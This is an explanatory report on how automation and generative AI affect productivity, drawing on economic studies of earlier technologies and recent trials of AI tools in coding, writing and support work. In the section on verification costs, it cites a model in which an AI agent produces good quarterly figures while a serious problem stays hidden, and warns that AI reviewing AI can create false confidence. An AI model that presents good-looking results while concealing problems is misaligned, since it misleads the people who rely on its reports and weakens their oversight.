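Autor and Thompson sort tasks by how much expertise each needs compared with the rest of the job. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did work that economists called routine, and computers took over much of it. Over about four decades, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%.

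Accounting software removed the filing and simple sums, so the remaining work was harder and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems removed the hardest part, so many more people could do what was left. Autor and Thompson measure the expertise a job requires by how specialized the words in each task's description are, which is clever but indirect. Across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was correlated with an 18% rise in wages.

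Sorting tasks by how routine they are predicts that both kinds of clerk should have done worse, while sorting them by the expertise they require predicts which way wages and employment move, and that they often move in opposite directions. Sorting by expertise also implies that one tool can affect workers in the same profession in opposite ways. For example, code-writing AI takes over the dull part of a senior engineer's job and the most valuable part of a junior's. The theory is about who gains, but it implies little about whether growth lasts.

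### Simple and complex tasks

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence, observe that AI now automates work that used to count as nonroutine, and they sort tasks by complexity instead. They score each task on four dimensions:

- how much specialized knowledge it needs that is hard to extract from training data
- how unclear its goal is
- how far its parts depend on one another, so that one failure ruins the whole
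- how much context it needs, such as a company's history or an industry's habits.

A task is complex if it scores high on at least three of the dimensions. The first dimension extends Acemoglu's distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. The scores apply to particular tasks, so writing an email may be simple and writing a merger agreement complex, though both are cognitive and nonroutine.

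Dividing work into routine and cognitive puts simple and complex cognitive tasks in the same group. Sorting by complexity suggests that a typical user gets most of the benefit of AI on the first attempt at a simple task, but has to explore and revise on a complex one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left open whether complexity changes the effect of AI, and more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks. Their counting rule might also classify proving a precisely stated theorem as simple, because the goal is clear and most of the context is in the statement, even though the proof needs deep knowledge and one bad step ruins it. The rule makes more sense as a guide to what AI can do early than as a ranking of intellectual difficulty.

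### Implementation and judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) come closest to addressing the growth question in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They separate carrying out a piece of work from two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see what could be improved. Payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do with a result, such as which treatment to choose after a correct diagnosis.

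In their simplest model, a designer improves a product step by step. At each step she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and the process ends when she fails to. If each improvement is worth M, the expected value of the whole process is

V = γ × M / (1 − γ)

A designer with γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and one with γ of 0.9 makes nine. Suppose a tool doubles M by making each improvement easier to make and better. The first designer gains the original M, and the second gains nine times that. The tool replaces skill at drawing and calculating but makes the ability to spot improvements more valuable.

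This leads to predictions that don't follow from sorting tasks into routine and cognitive. Inequality may fall at first, as a tool replaces what skilled workers did better than others, and then rise again as differences in judgment matter more. Firms may also automate less completely as tools improve, because full automation requires someone to specify the judgment in advance, and better tools make judgment more valuable. The model covers both computers and AI, so it involves no sharp break between them.

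A break could come from AI raising γ, which the tool in the example leaves unchanged. If AI raised the second designer's γ from 0.9 to 0.95, the value of the process would rise from 9M to 19M, a larger gain than doubling M would bring. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this, since generative AI can supply some of both kinds of judgment in their general model.

### Producing output and producing ideas

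None of these alternatives was designed to separate one-time gains from lasting ones. Distinguishing work that produces output from work that produces ideas serves that purpose better. This distinction does not follow the old categories. A technician in a drug laboratory who pipettes the same liquid into a thousand wells does manual, routine work that produces ideas, while a copywriter drafting the fifth version of an advertisement does creative work that produces output.

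The diminishing returns claimed for automating routine tasks also apply to cognitive tasks that produce output. Automating any fixed set of output tasks, whether welding, drafting contracts or diagnosing patients, raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, as long as people still do other essential tasks. The exception is still an economy in which machines can make more machines without people.

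The optimistic half of the argument holds only for the minority of cognitive work that produces ideas and the routine work that supports it. Even there, the conditions from growth theory still apply. With φ below one, a single improvement in research eventually leaves output higher but growth no faster, so AI would have to keep taking over more research tasks to sustain faster growth. Automating arithmetic took over one such task but left people to choose the problems. If AI also leaves that choice to people, faster calculation, coding and drafting will speed up each research step, but people will still have to work out the next one.

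## What earlier waves of automation did to productivity

Steam engines, electric motors, computers and industrial robots mostly took over tasks that produce output rather than ideas. If the theory is right, each should have sped up productivity growth only while firms were adopting it. Economists have estimated how many percentage points each one added to annual growth, which allows a rough check of this prediction.

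The figures for steam and computers come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and those for electricity from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. The studies behind the robot figures appear below.

| Technology | Early years | Largest contribution | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 0.02 (1800–1830) | 0.38 (1850–1870) | 0.21 (1870–1910) |
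| Electricity (US) | About 0.35 (1899–1919) | 0.98 (1919–1929) | No estimate |
| Computers, software and communications equipment (US) | 0.68 (1974–1990) | 1.79 (1996–2001) | Lower after the early 2000s |
| Industrial robots (17 countries) | No estimate | 0.36 (1993–2007) | No significant effect (2008–2015) |

The first three rows add the growth in equipment per worker, weighted by the share of national income that the equipment earns, to the saving from producing the same service more cheaply. For example, stationary steam engines earned 2.2% of British income around 1910, and horsepower per worker had grown by 3.9% a year since 1870, which gives 0.09 points a year. Over the same forty years, the real cost of running one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across all the horsepower in use, that saved 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year. Steam engines therefore added 0.14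 points a year, and railways bring the total to 0.21.

These estimates leave out gains that spill over to users, such as a better factory layout, unless someone has measured those separately. They also ignore what firms would have bought instead. A mill without a steam engine would have had a waterwheel, so the loss from never inventing steam would be smaller than estimated.

### Steam

Steam took over work that muscle, water and wind had done, such as pumping out mines, turning mill machinery and hauling goods. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 British steam engines still supplied no more power than waterwheels and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Crafts cites an estimate that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

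Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power was cheaper for most users. Tin mines in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Textile mills had to wait for better boilers, which arrived in the 1840s. By the early twentieth century, the best engines used about a fifteenth as much coal for the same work as engines built before Watt. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine.

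Steam's contribution to British productivity growth nearly halved after 1870, entirely because the contribution from railways fell. Railways had added 0.26 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, when railway capital per worker was growing by almost 6% a year. After 1870 that capital grew by only 0.4% a year, because Britain had already built its main lines, and the railways' contribution dropped to 0.07 points. The contribution from stationary engines rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.14 points, as factories kept installing them. The gain from steam therefore faded where adoption was complete, even though engines were still improving.

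By the growth accounts that Crafts uses, British output per worker rose by about 1.2% a year from 1831 to 1873 and at the same pace from 1873 to 1899. It then slowed to about 0.5% a year up to 1913, although Crafts warns that such comparisons depend heavily on the years chosen. Crafts rejects some historians' view that the gains from steam running out caused a late-Victorian slowdown, because steam's contribution to TFP growth fell by only about 0.1 percentage points and industry was still mechanizing quickly.

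Counting spillovers is unlikely to raise steam's early contribution to productivity growth by much. The famous textile machines of the eighteenth century were first built for other sources of power. Even if steam caused all TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, that would add only 0.22 percentage points a year to its contribution. The total would still be lower than the contribution of computers before 1995.

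### Factory electrification

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. American manufacturers replaced this system with electric motors between 1880 and 1930, as *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes in detail. The main productivity gain came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

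David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in productivity gains from electrification mainly to the cost of replacing factories built for steam, which still worked. Owners instead used group drive, in which one motor turned a section of shafting for a group of machines. This could save energy, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts were. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies began to displace small generators in individual plants.

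In the 1920s firms built many new factories and could give each machine its own motor, a system called unit drive. Without heavy overhead shafts, the buildings could be lighter and have a single story. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, which cut the time spent moving materials. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

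TFP in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

Group drive, in which electric motors turned a factory's old shafts, is an example of automation that stopped raising productivity within a plant. Once a factory had installed these motors, more of the same kind could add little. The large gains required a different building and a different order of work, so the number of motors would have been a poor guide to productivity.

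Electricity was only one reason productivity grew in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. This gave employers more reason to save labor and keep reliable workers. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labor market reinforced each other, partly because an interruption cost more in a plant where materials moved quickly from one machine to the next.

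Crafts separates the effects by using their comparison across industries, in which productivity growth sped up most in the industries that adopted unit drive fastest. On that basis, unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this comes to 0.7 points for the country as a whole, almost three quarters of electricity's contribution in the 1920s. Without unit drive, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year.

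Crafts's estimates stop in 1929, so we can't use them to date the end of the gain. Four fifths of factory power was already electric by then, so this change had little further to go. But David and Wright argue that the surge in many ways began a period of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. If they are right, electrification gave more than a brief boost, although other technologies must account for much of the later growth.

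### Offices and telephone exchanges

There is much less evidence on offices. Typewriters and adding machines changed clerical work long before computers did, and telephone companies spent much of the twentieth century replacing switchboard operators with dial exchanges. Economists have studied how such changes affected workers more closely than how they affected growth. Crafts remarked in 2001 that nobody had seriously examined whether electricity had reorganized offices as it had reorganized factories.

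The theory suggests why a technology can replace almost an entire occupation without any visible effect on a country's growth. Suppose telephone operators had accounted for 0.5% of all costs and dial exchanges did their work for free. If σ were 0.3 and all the operators moved to other work, output would eventually be about 0.7% higher. Spread over forty years, that is less than 0.02 percentage points a year.

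### Computers

Unlike separate office machines, a single computer could calculate, keep records and send information. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts's comparison of information technology with steam suggests that Solow expected too much too soon. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did.

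Its contribution later grew to more than twice that. The table uses estimates for US nonfarm businesses that Crafts reproduces from the Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From information technology | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

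In these figures, information technology accounts for the entire speed-up, since the contribution of everything else hardly changed. The last row is steady partly by luck, because an earlier version of the estimates showed productivity rising faster outside the computer industry as well. US statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, which no one has done for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the pre-1995 figures, enough to put computers roughly level with electricity between 1899 and 1929.

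Much of the late-1990s productivity gain came from making computers rather than using them. Total factor productivity growth in the computer and chip industries contributed 0.77 of the 1.79 points, and firms buying more equipment and software contributed the other 1.02.

Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before that growth "petered out". The surge ended within about a decade and was the only one since productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

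The share of income going to computers helps explain the timing. Between 1996 and 2000 the stock of computer hardware grew by about 36% a year and earned 1.8% of income, so it added about 0.65 percentage points to growth. A fall in either number reduces the contribution. The income share of information technology, a broader measure that Jones and Tonetti use, has fallen by about 30% since its peak around 2000, so the same percentage increase in computing per worker now adds about 30% less to growth. One would expect this pattern if firms had found the most valuable uses for computers and kept making the same tasks cheaper.

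### Industrial robots

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) is the most detailed study of robots. It covers 14 industries in 17 countries (the United States, South Korea, Australia and 14 European countries) from 1993 to 2007. Its robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which counts only machines that can be reprogrammed, can do more than one job and move along at least three axes.

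Robots became much cheaper in these years, with their quality-adjusted price in 2005 at about a fifth of its 1990 level. Robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48 on average, with the largest increases in Germany and among makers of cars and other transport equipment.

Graetz and Michaels asked whether productivity grew faster in the industries that added the most robots. For example, they could compare German carmakers with German food producers, and with carmakers in other countries. Output per hour grew 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year faster in the industries that ranked highest for robots added than in those that ranked lowest, depending on the controls.

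They also considered that successful industries may buy more robots. Using data from 1980, before robots were common, they calculated what share of each US industry's hours went to occupations that robots could later replace, at least in part. Robots could not have caused the differences in these shares. Industries with a higher share bought more robots once prices fell, and their productivity grew faster. Total hours worked did not change significantly, although there was some evidence that low-skilled workers lost hours.

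Using the low end of their estimates, Graetz and Michaels calculated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth and 0.37 points to GDP growth. The productivity figure also appears in the published version, *Robots at Work* (2018). Labor productivity was growing by 2% a year, so robots supplied about a sixth of that growth. This is a large share for machines that made up just over 2% of all capital, according to their Robohub article *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* (2015). Robots' annual contribution to productivity growth was about as large as steam's at its peak, between 1850 and 1870.

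Graetz and Michaels also found diminishing returns. They divided the industries into four groups, from those that added the fewest robots to those that added the most. Productivity in the top group grew about 3.2 percentage points a year faster than in the bottom group. The third group's lead over the bottom group was smaller, and the second's was too small to measure reliably. The top group had added more than ten times as many robots as the third, and the third more than ten times as many as the second, but the gains did not grow nearly as much. They concluded that ever more robots are "not a panacea for growth".

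The pattern may partly reflect which industries the groups contain. In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) point out that manufacturing industries added about 2 robots per million hours on average, while farming, mining, construction, utilities and education added 0.08. The original comparison is therefore largely between manufacturing and the rest of the economy, which differ in many other ways. Within manufacturing alone, the simple link between robots and productivity disappeared, but it returned when they adjusted for the workforce's age and share of women.

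The published version of *Robots at work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2024) finds an effect on labor productivity about half the size of the original estimate. If the same correction applies to the headline figure, robots added about 0.18 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. The evidence for diminishing returns is also weaker, because a jump between manufacturing and other sectors can look like a flattening curve.

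Bekhtiar and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on productivity between 2008 and 2015. This is weak evidence that the gain faded, because the period is short and begins with a financial crisis, and the data for those years lack the workforce details that mattered so much in the earlier period.

US industry had 35 robots per 10,000 workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020, according to Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen's *Robots and Workers* (2025). They found that Dutch firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more than similar firms that did not, with 4% more workers, so output per worker was about 11% higher. Some of the extra output may be sales taken from rivals, and employment fell at competing firms, so the gain to the whole economy is smaller than the adopters' gains added together.

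### Automation as a whole since 1950

Estimates for separate technologies can't tell us how much growth would have been lost without automation altogether. Jones and Tonetti approach this by splitting US TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The formula has no term for switching a task from a person to a machine, because the switch itself saves nothing. How much growth one credits to automation therefore depends on how much of the machine's later improvement one counts. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. Google contributed almost nothing in its first year, but a great deal if one counts everything it has done since.

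For the private business sector since 1950, they start from a measure of how productive labor has become, which grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that growth arose because people could concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and with σ at 0.3 this accounts for 2.4 points (1.7 × 1.43). That leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and for all other sources together. Since TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people:

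−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2

The split also explains their finding that keeping machines on their 1950 tasks would have eliminated at least 87% of later TFP growth. The machines would have kept improving, but their tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. With so small a share, even fast improvement in machines would have added almost nothing to TFP growth, which would have been about one percentage point a year lower.

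The estimates for single industries freeze the tasks in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Half of TFP growth disappears in retail and software, and 57% in car manufacturing. Only 20% disappears in the computer industry, where productivity grew by 12.8% a year and much of the growth had other sources.

The result depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

| Private business, since 1950 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, tasks automated at half the speed |
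|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (points a year, at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing tasks in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

The loss varies with σ, but even at σ = 0.1 more than half of the growth depends on automating new tasks. At σ = 0.5 the loss exceeds 100%, which means TFP would have fallen without that automation.

The last column is much more damaging. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated speed, nearly all TFP growth could have come from people and other sources, and machines need hardly have improved faster than people. Jones and Tonetti leave the cell for lost growth empty. The minimum loss their formula could establish would be no more than about 4%, since capital's share is 42% and machines' lead over people is 0.1 percentage points a year. The actual loss might be larger, but the method could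 no longer show it.

Halving the speed of automation is not an extreme change, and it would mean machines did about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. Which figure is closer to the truth is hard to say, because it depends on how one divides work into tasks and what counts as automated.

ChatGPT's Deep Research tool made those choices. Jones and Tonetti first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, then to estimate the fraction of each task that was automated at ten-year intervals. Every task counts equally. The tasks had to exist in 1950 as well as today, so the list leaves out work such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants instead, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the answers vary. The published instructions for car manufacturing also tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms"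 that had automated a task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture. This mistake may not have affected the results, but it shows that this kind of measurement is still at an early stage.

By standard calculations, the productivity of capital in US business has fallen by about 1% a year since 1950, although nobody thinks that machines have become worse. Automation offers an explanation, because it spreads the same capital over more and more tasks. Young (2025) found the same decline with a different measure of output. Other explanations are possible, such as capital going to the wrong firms, but they would have to explain a decline that has lasted seventy years.

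### Why growth did not fade with each wave

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, while the contributions of particular technologies rose and fell. None of the largest contributions in the first table lasted more than about two decades, and new technologies did not always arrive in time to keep growth steady. Productivity in US manufacturing barely grew for thirty years before the boom of the 1920s, and growth across the economy slowed in the 1970s and again after the computer boom.

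History therefore supports part of the claim about routine automation. Railways and computers gave productivity a boost that faded, and robots may have done the same. Electricity probably did too, though the estimates end too early to confirm it. Railways and computers were still improving when their contributions fell, but by then Britain had built its railways and American firms were spending a shrinking share of their income on computers.

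It gives much less support to the broader idea that automation itself has been running out. If Jones and Tonetti are even roughly right, most growth since 1950 came from using machines for new tasks, and this continued at a fairly steady pace for seven decades. They find that the pace has slowed slightly since 2000, which would fit the view that programmers were running short of tasks whose rules they could write down. If so, software that learns would come at a useful time. But the slowdown is small, and the estimates, which could be wrong by half, are too imprecise to confirm it.

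Earlier waves of automation also give no reason to expect that automating work will have a different effect merely because the work is cognitive. Computers took over more cognitive work than any earlier machine, though most of it was routine, and their boost to growth was larger than steam's but much shorter. Generative AI could follow the same course if it only makes existing office tasks cheaper.

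## Gains and checking costs in everyday cognitive work

Drafting reports, answering customers and writing routine code are output tasks, so in growth theory automating them brings a one-time gain. Experiments since 2023 have measured how large the gain is for particular kinds of work and whether better tools keep adding to it. They also suggest that people often have to check what the machine produces, which is work the growth formulas leave out.

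### Early experiments

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant increased the problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The often-quoted average of 14% comes from the working paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), which put the gain for novices at 34%.

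This pattern suggests a limit to the gains. If the tool mainly teaches novices what the best agents already do, the gains stop growing once everyone works like the best agents. A later model could raise the limit, but only by solving customers' problems better than the best agents can.

In a 2023 randomized experiment, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing assignments, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders scored their texts about 18% higher. Baily and colleagues note that these writers shifted from drafting to generating ideas and editing. No employer had to rely on the texts, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much work it takes to check facts.

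In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary of the model's abilities the "jagged technological frontier". The consultants could not reliably tell which tasks the model could do well, and it wrote equally fluently on those it could not.

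Early results for programming were mostly positive. Baily and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues' finding that programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set task almost 56% faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26% from a larger randomized trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm. The gains were mostly among junior developers, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code well.

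METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the opposite for experts in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of major open-source projects, who provided 246 tasks from their to-do lists. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

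### What happened with newer tools

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI now cut the time per task by 18%, enough to finish 22% more tasks in an hour. For the new developers, it cut the time per task by 4%. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown, so neither result proves a gain.

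METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. In a survey, between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time records hard to interpret. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the measured one, but can't tell from the trial how much larger.

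*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), finds that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall, 12% on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The gain was modest even on the tasks where developers expected the most help, but they had already held back many such tasks from the experiment.

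METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). Some used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and others used its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

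So better models were still bringing large gains in 2026, at least on this task. But the pilot doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, and its task is unusually easy to check, since running the program shows how fast it is. The pilot is a fair test of whether models keep getting more useful when their work is easy to check.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, provide the best evidence on what happens after code is written. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier.

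A developer saves a group of related changes as a commit, then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes before they become part of the project. A release is a packaged version for users. The table shows activity after a developer had adopted all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Measure | Activity with AI (1 = without AI) |
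|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code and raised releases by 10%. Interactive agents raised the lines of code more than eightfold and releases by 20%. These two effects account for the whole 30% rise in releases, so agents that work alone seem to have added almost no releases, though they brought the rise in commits from 140% to 180%. This may reflect diminishing returns, but these agents are the newest tools, and many of the projects they worked on may not have had a release yet.

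Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, especially reviewing, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort of 0.25 at each stage. This estimate is the closest yet to a direct measurement of σ for AI, and it is near the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti borrowed from studies of capital and labor. However, it depends on a model in which human work at the later stages limits output. Developers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to release, and a release with more features still counts as one release.

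Other data support the idea that reviewing is a bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Across 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains. These are a vendor's figures and don't come from an experiment, so some of the extra bugs may have other causes.

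Producing more of something also doesn't mean people will want it. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had multiplied since mid-2025 on three of the four marketplaces they studied, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of them. They also cite Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. In both markets, the scarce input may be the time people have to use apps or read books, which better drafting does not increase.

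### The verification tax

Frey thinks the need for checking makes AI less promising than computers were, the opposite of what optimists expect. A spreadsheet may contain a wrong number somebody typed in, but it "did not invent arithmetic", and a search engine may return a useless page, but it does not make up a source. AI can produce something false that looks just like something true, and checking it takes the expertise the AI was supposed to replace.

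In April 2026, the prestigious law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for an emergency court motion that contained citations invented by AI. The firm's own review had missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

Part of the difference between automating routine tasks and using generative AI is how checking time grows with output. Suppose testing a payroll program takes 1,000 hours and the program then prints a million payslips. That is less than four seconds of testing per payslip. If AI drafts a million letters and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, the checking takes about 167,000 hours. Programmers can test a fixed set of rules once, but a learned model may answer a question correctly today and get a similar one wrong tomorrow.

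Frey calls the cost of checking the verification tax:

net gain = time saved producing − time spent checking

Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a report without AI. AI can draft it, but the analyst is responsible for the report and needs an hour and a half to check any draft, good or bad.

| Time to get a draft | Time to check it | Net gain per report | Share of time spent checking | Reports in a 40-hour week |
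|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 4 hours | None | | 0% | 10 |
| 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 43% | 11.4 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 60% | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 75% | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 hours | 2.25 hours | 86% | 22.9 |
| None | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26.7 |

The first halving of drafting time raises weekly output by 40%, the second by 25% and the third by 14%. Once drafting takes 15 minutes, halving it again would add only 8%, while halving the checking time would add 75%. If checking took more than four hours, the analyst would be slower even with instant drafts.

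This is the weak-link argument applied to one person's working day, except that automation creates the weak link. In the growth models, the weak links are old tasks that machines haven't reached yet. Here the weak link is checking, which becomes a separate task when AI writes the report. An analyst who writes a report by hand does most of the checking along the way.

Frey uses this to explain why the experiments disagree. Support questions are fairly standard, and an agent can soon see whether an answer has solved the problem, so the assistant raised productivity. The developers in METR's first trial worked on large projects they knew well, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The explanation fits both results, but checking may not have caused the difference, because the studies also used different tools and measured different kinds of work.

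### A model of what people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the same idea into an economic model. A firm can safely hand a task to AI if two conditions hold. The machine must do the task for less than a worker's wage, and the cost of checking the result must be less than the firm is willing to spend on it. They write the second cost as:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

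A compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, reports many errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may not show for years. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour reviewing the work, because someone is liable for the outcome until it is known. Experience shortens the wait, since a veteran can often see early where a plan will fail. But if an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time and earns five times the wage, checking costs 25% more.

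The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to check, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Their examples include corporate strategy, where an agent can produce good quarterly figures while a serious problem stays hidden. They expect this zone to grow because computing gets cheaper every year and human time doesn't.

The supply of checkers may also shrink. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work, and they lose it gradually:

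experience in the long run = (hours of routine work + hours of deliberate practice) / rate at which experience fades

If AI cuts junior lawyers' routine work from 30 hours a week to 10 and nothing replaces the lost hours, their experience eventually falls to a third of its old level. At the same wage, checking then costs three times as much. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the whole decline, a shortage of experienced people would take years to develop.

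Catalini and colleagues write that society's verification capacity strictly caps the value AI can create, but their production equation doesn't by itself imply a cap. It combines measurable and unmeasurable work with an elasticity of substitution of one, so neither is a weak link. If people could check a constant share of what agents do, output would keep rising as agents multiplied. Output reaches a ceiling only if that share falls as fast as the number of agents grows, which would happen if people could check only a fixed amount. Catalini and colleagues argue that the amount is fixed because human time is limited.

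They also define verification so that it can't easily be automated. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that code either passes or fails, they count it as execution, not verification. If every check that a machine learns to do stops counting as verification, verification will always look like the bottleneck. The label "routine" raised the same problem. It is more useful to ask how much of today's checking machines will take over, and how soon.

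### How checking could get cheaper

There are good reasons to expect that some cognitive work will need less checking by people. A developer can write a test once and run it on every later version of the code, so the work of checking is done once, as it is when testing a payroll program. Mathematicians can have software check a proof line by line. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI for tasks like these without understanding how it reached the answer.

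Firms are using more code that no person wrote. According to *Vibe Coding*, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. These figures do not include the time spent on approvals.

AI can also review AI. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its drafts and a reviewing model misses one mistake in ten. If the two fail independently, only 1% of drafts still contain a mistake after review. If the reviewer was trained on the same data and misses eight mistakes in ten, 8% of drafts still contain one. Catalini and colleagues warn that this second case is likelier and that it creates false confidence. How much the two models' errors overlap has to be measured, and it probably depends on whether the reviewer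 can run the code or only read it.

Error rates are falling too. Human Progress reproduces results from a benchmark of paid freelance projects, in which human judges compare AI's work with a professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and Fable 5 later reached 16.1%. A client would still have to check the AI's work closely, since it fell short on about five projects out of six.

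Fewer errors don't shorten checking automatically, because the analyst has to read a report to learn that it is correct. What they change is whether checking is worth the time:

error rate below which checking doesn't pay = time to check / time lost to an undetected error

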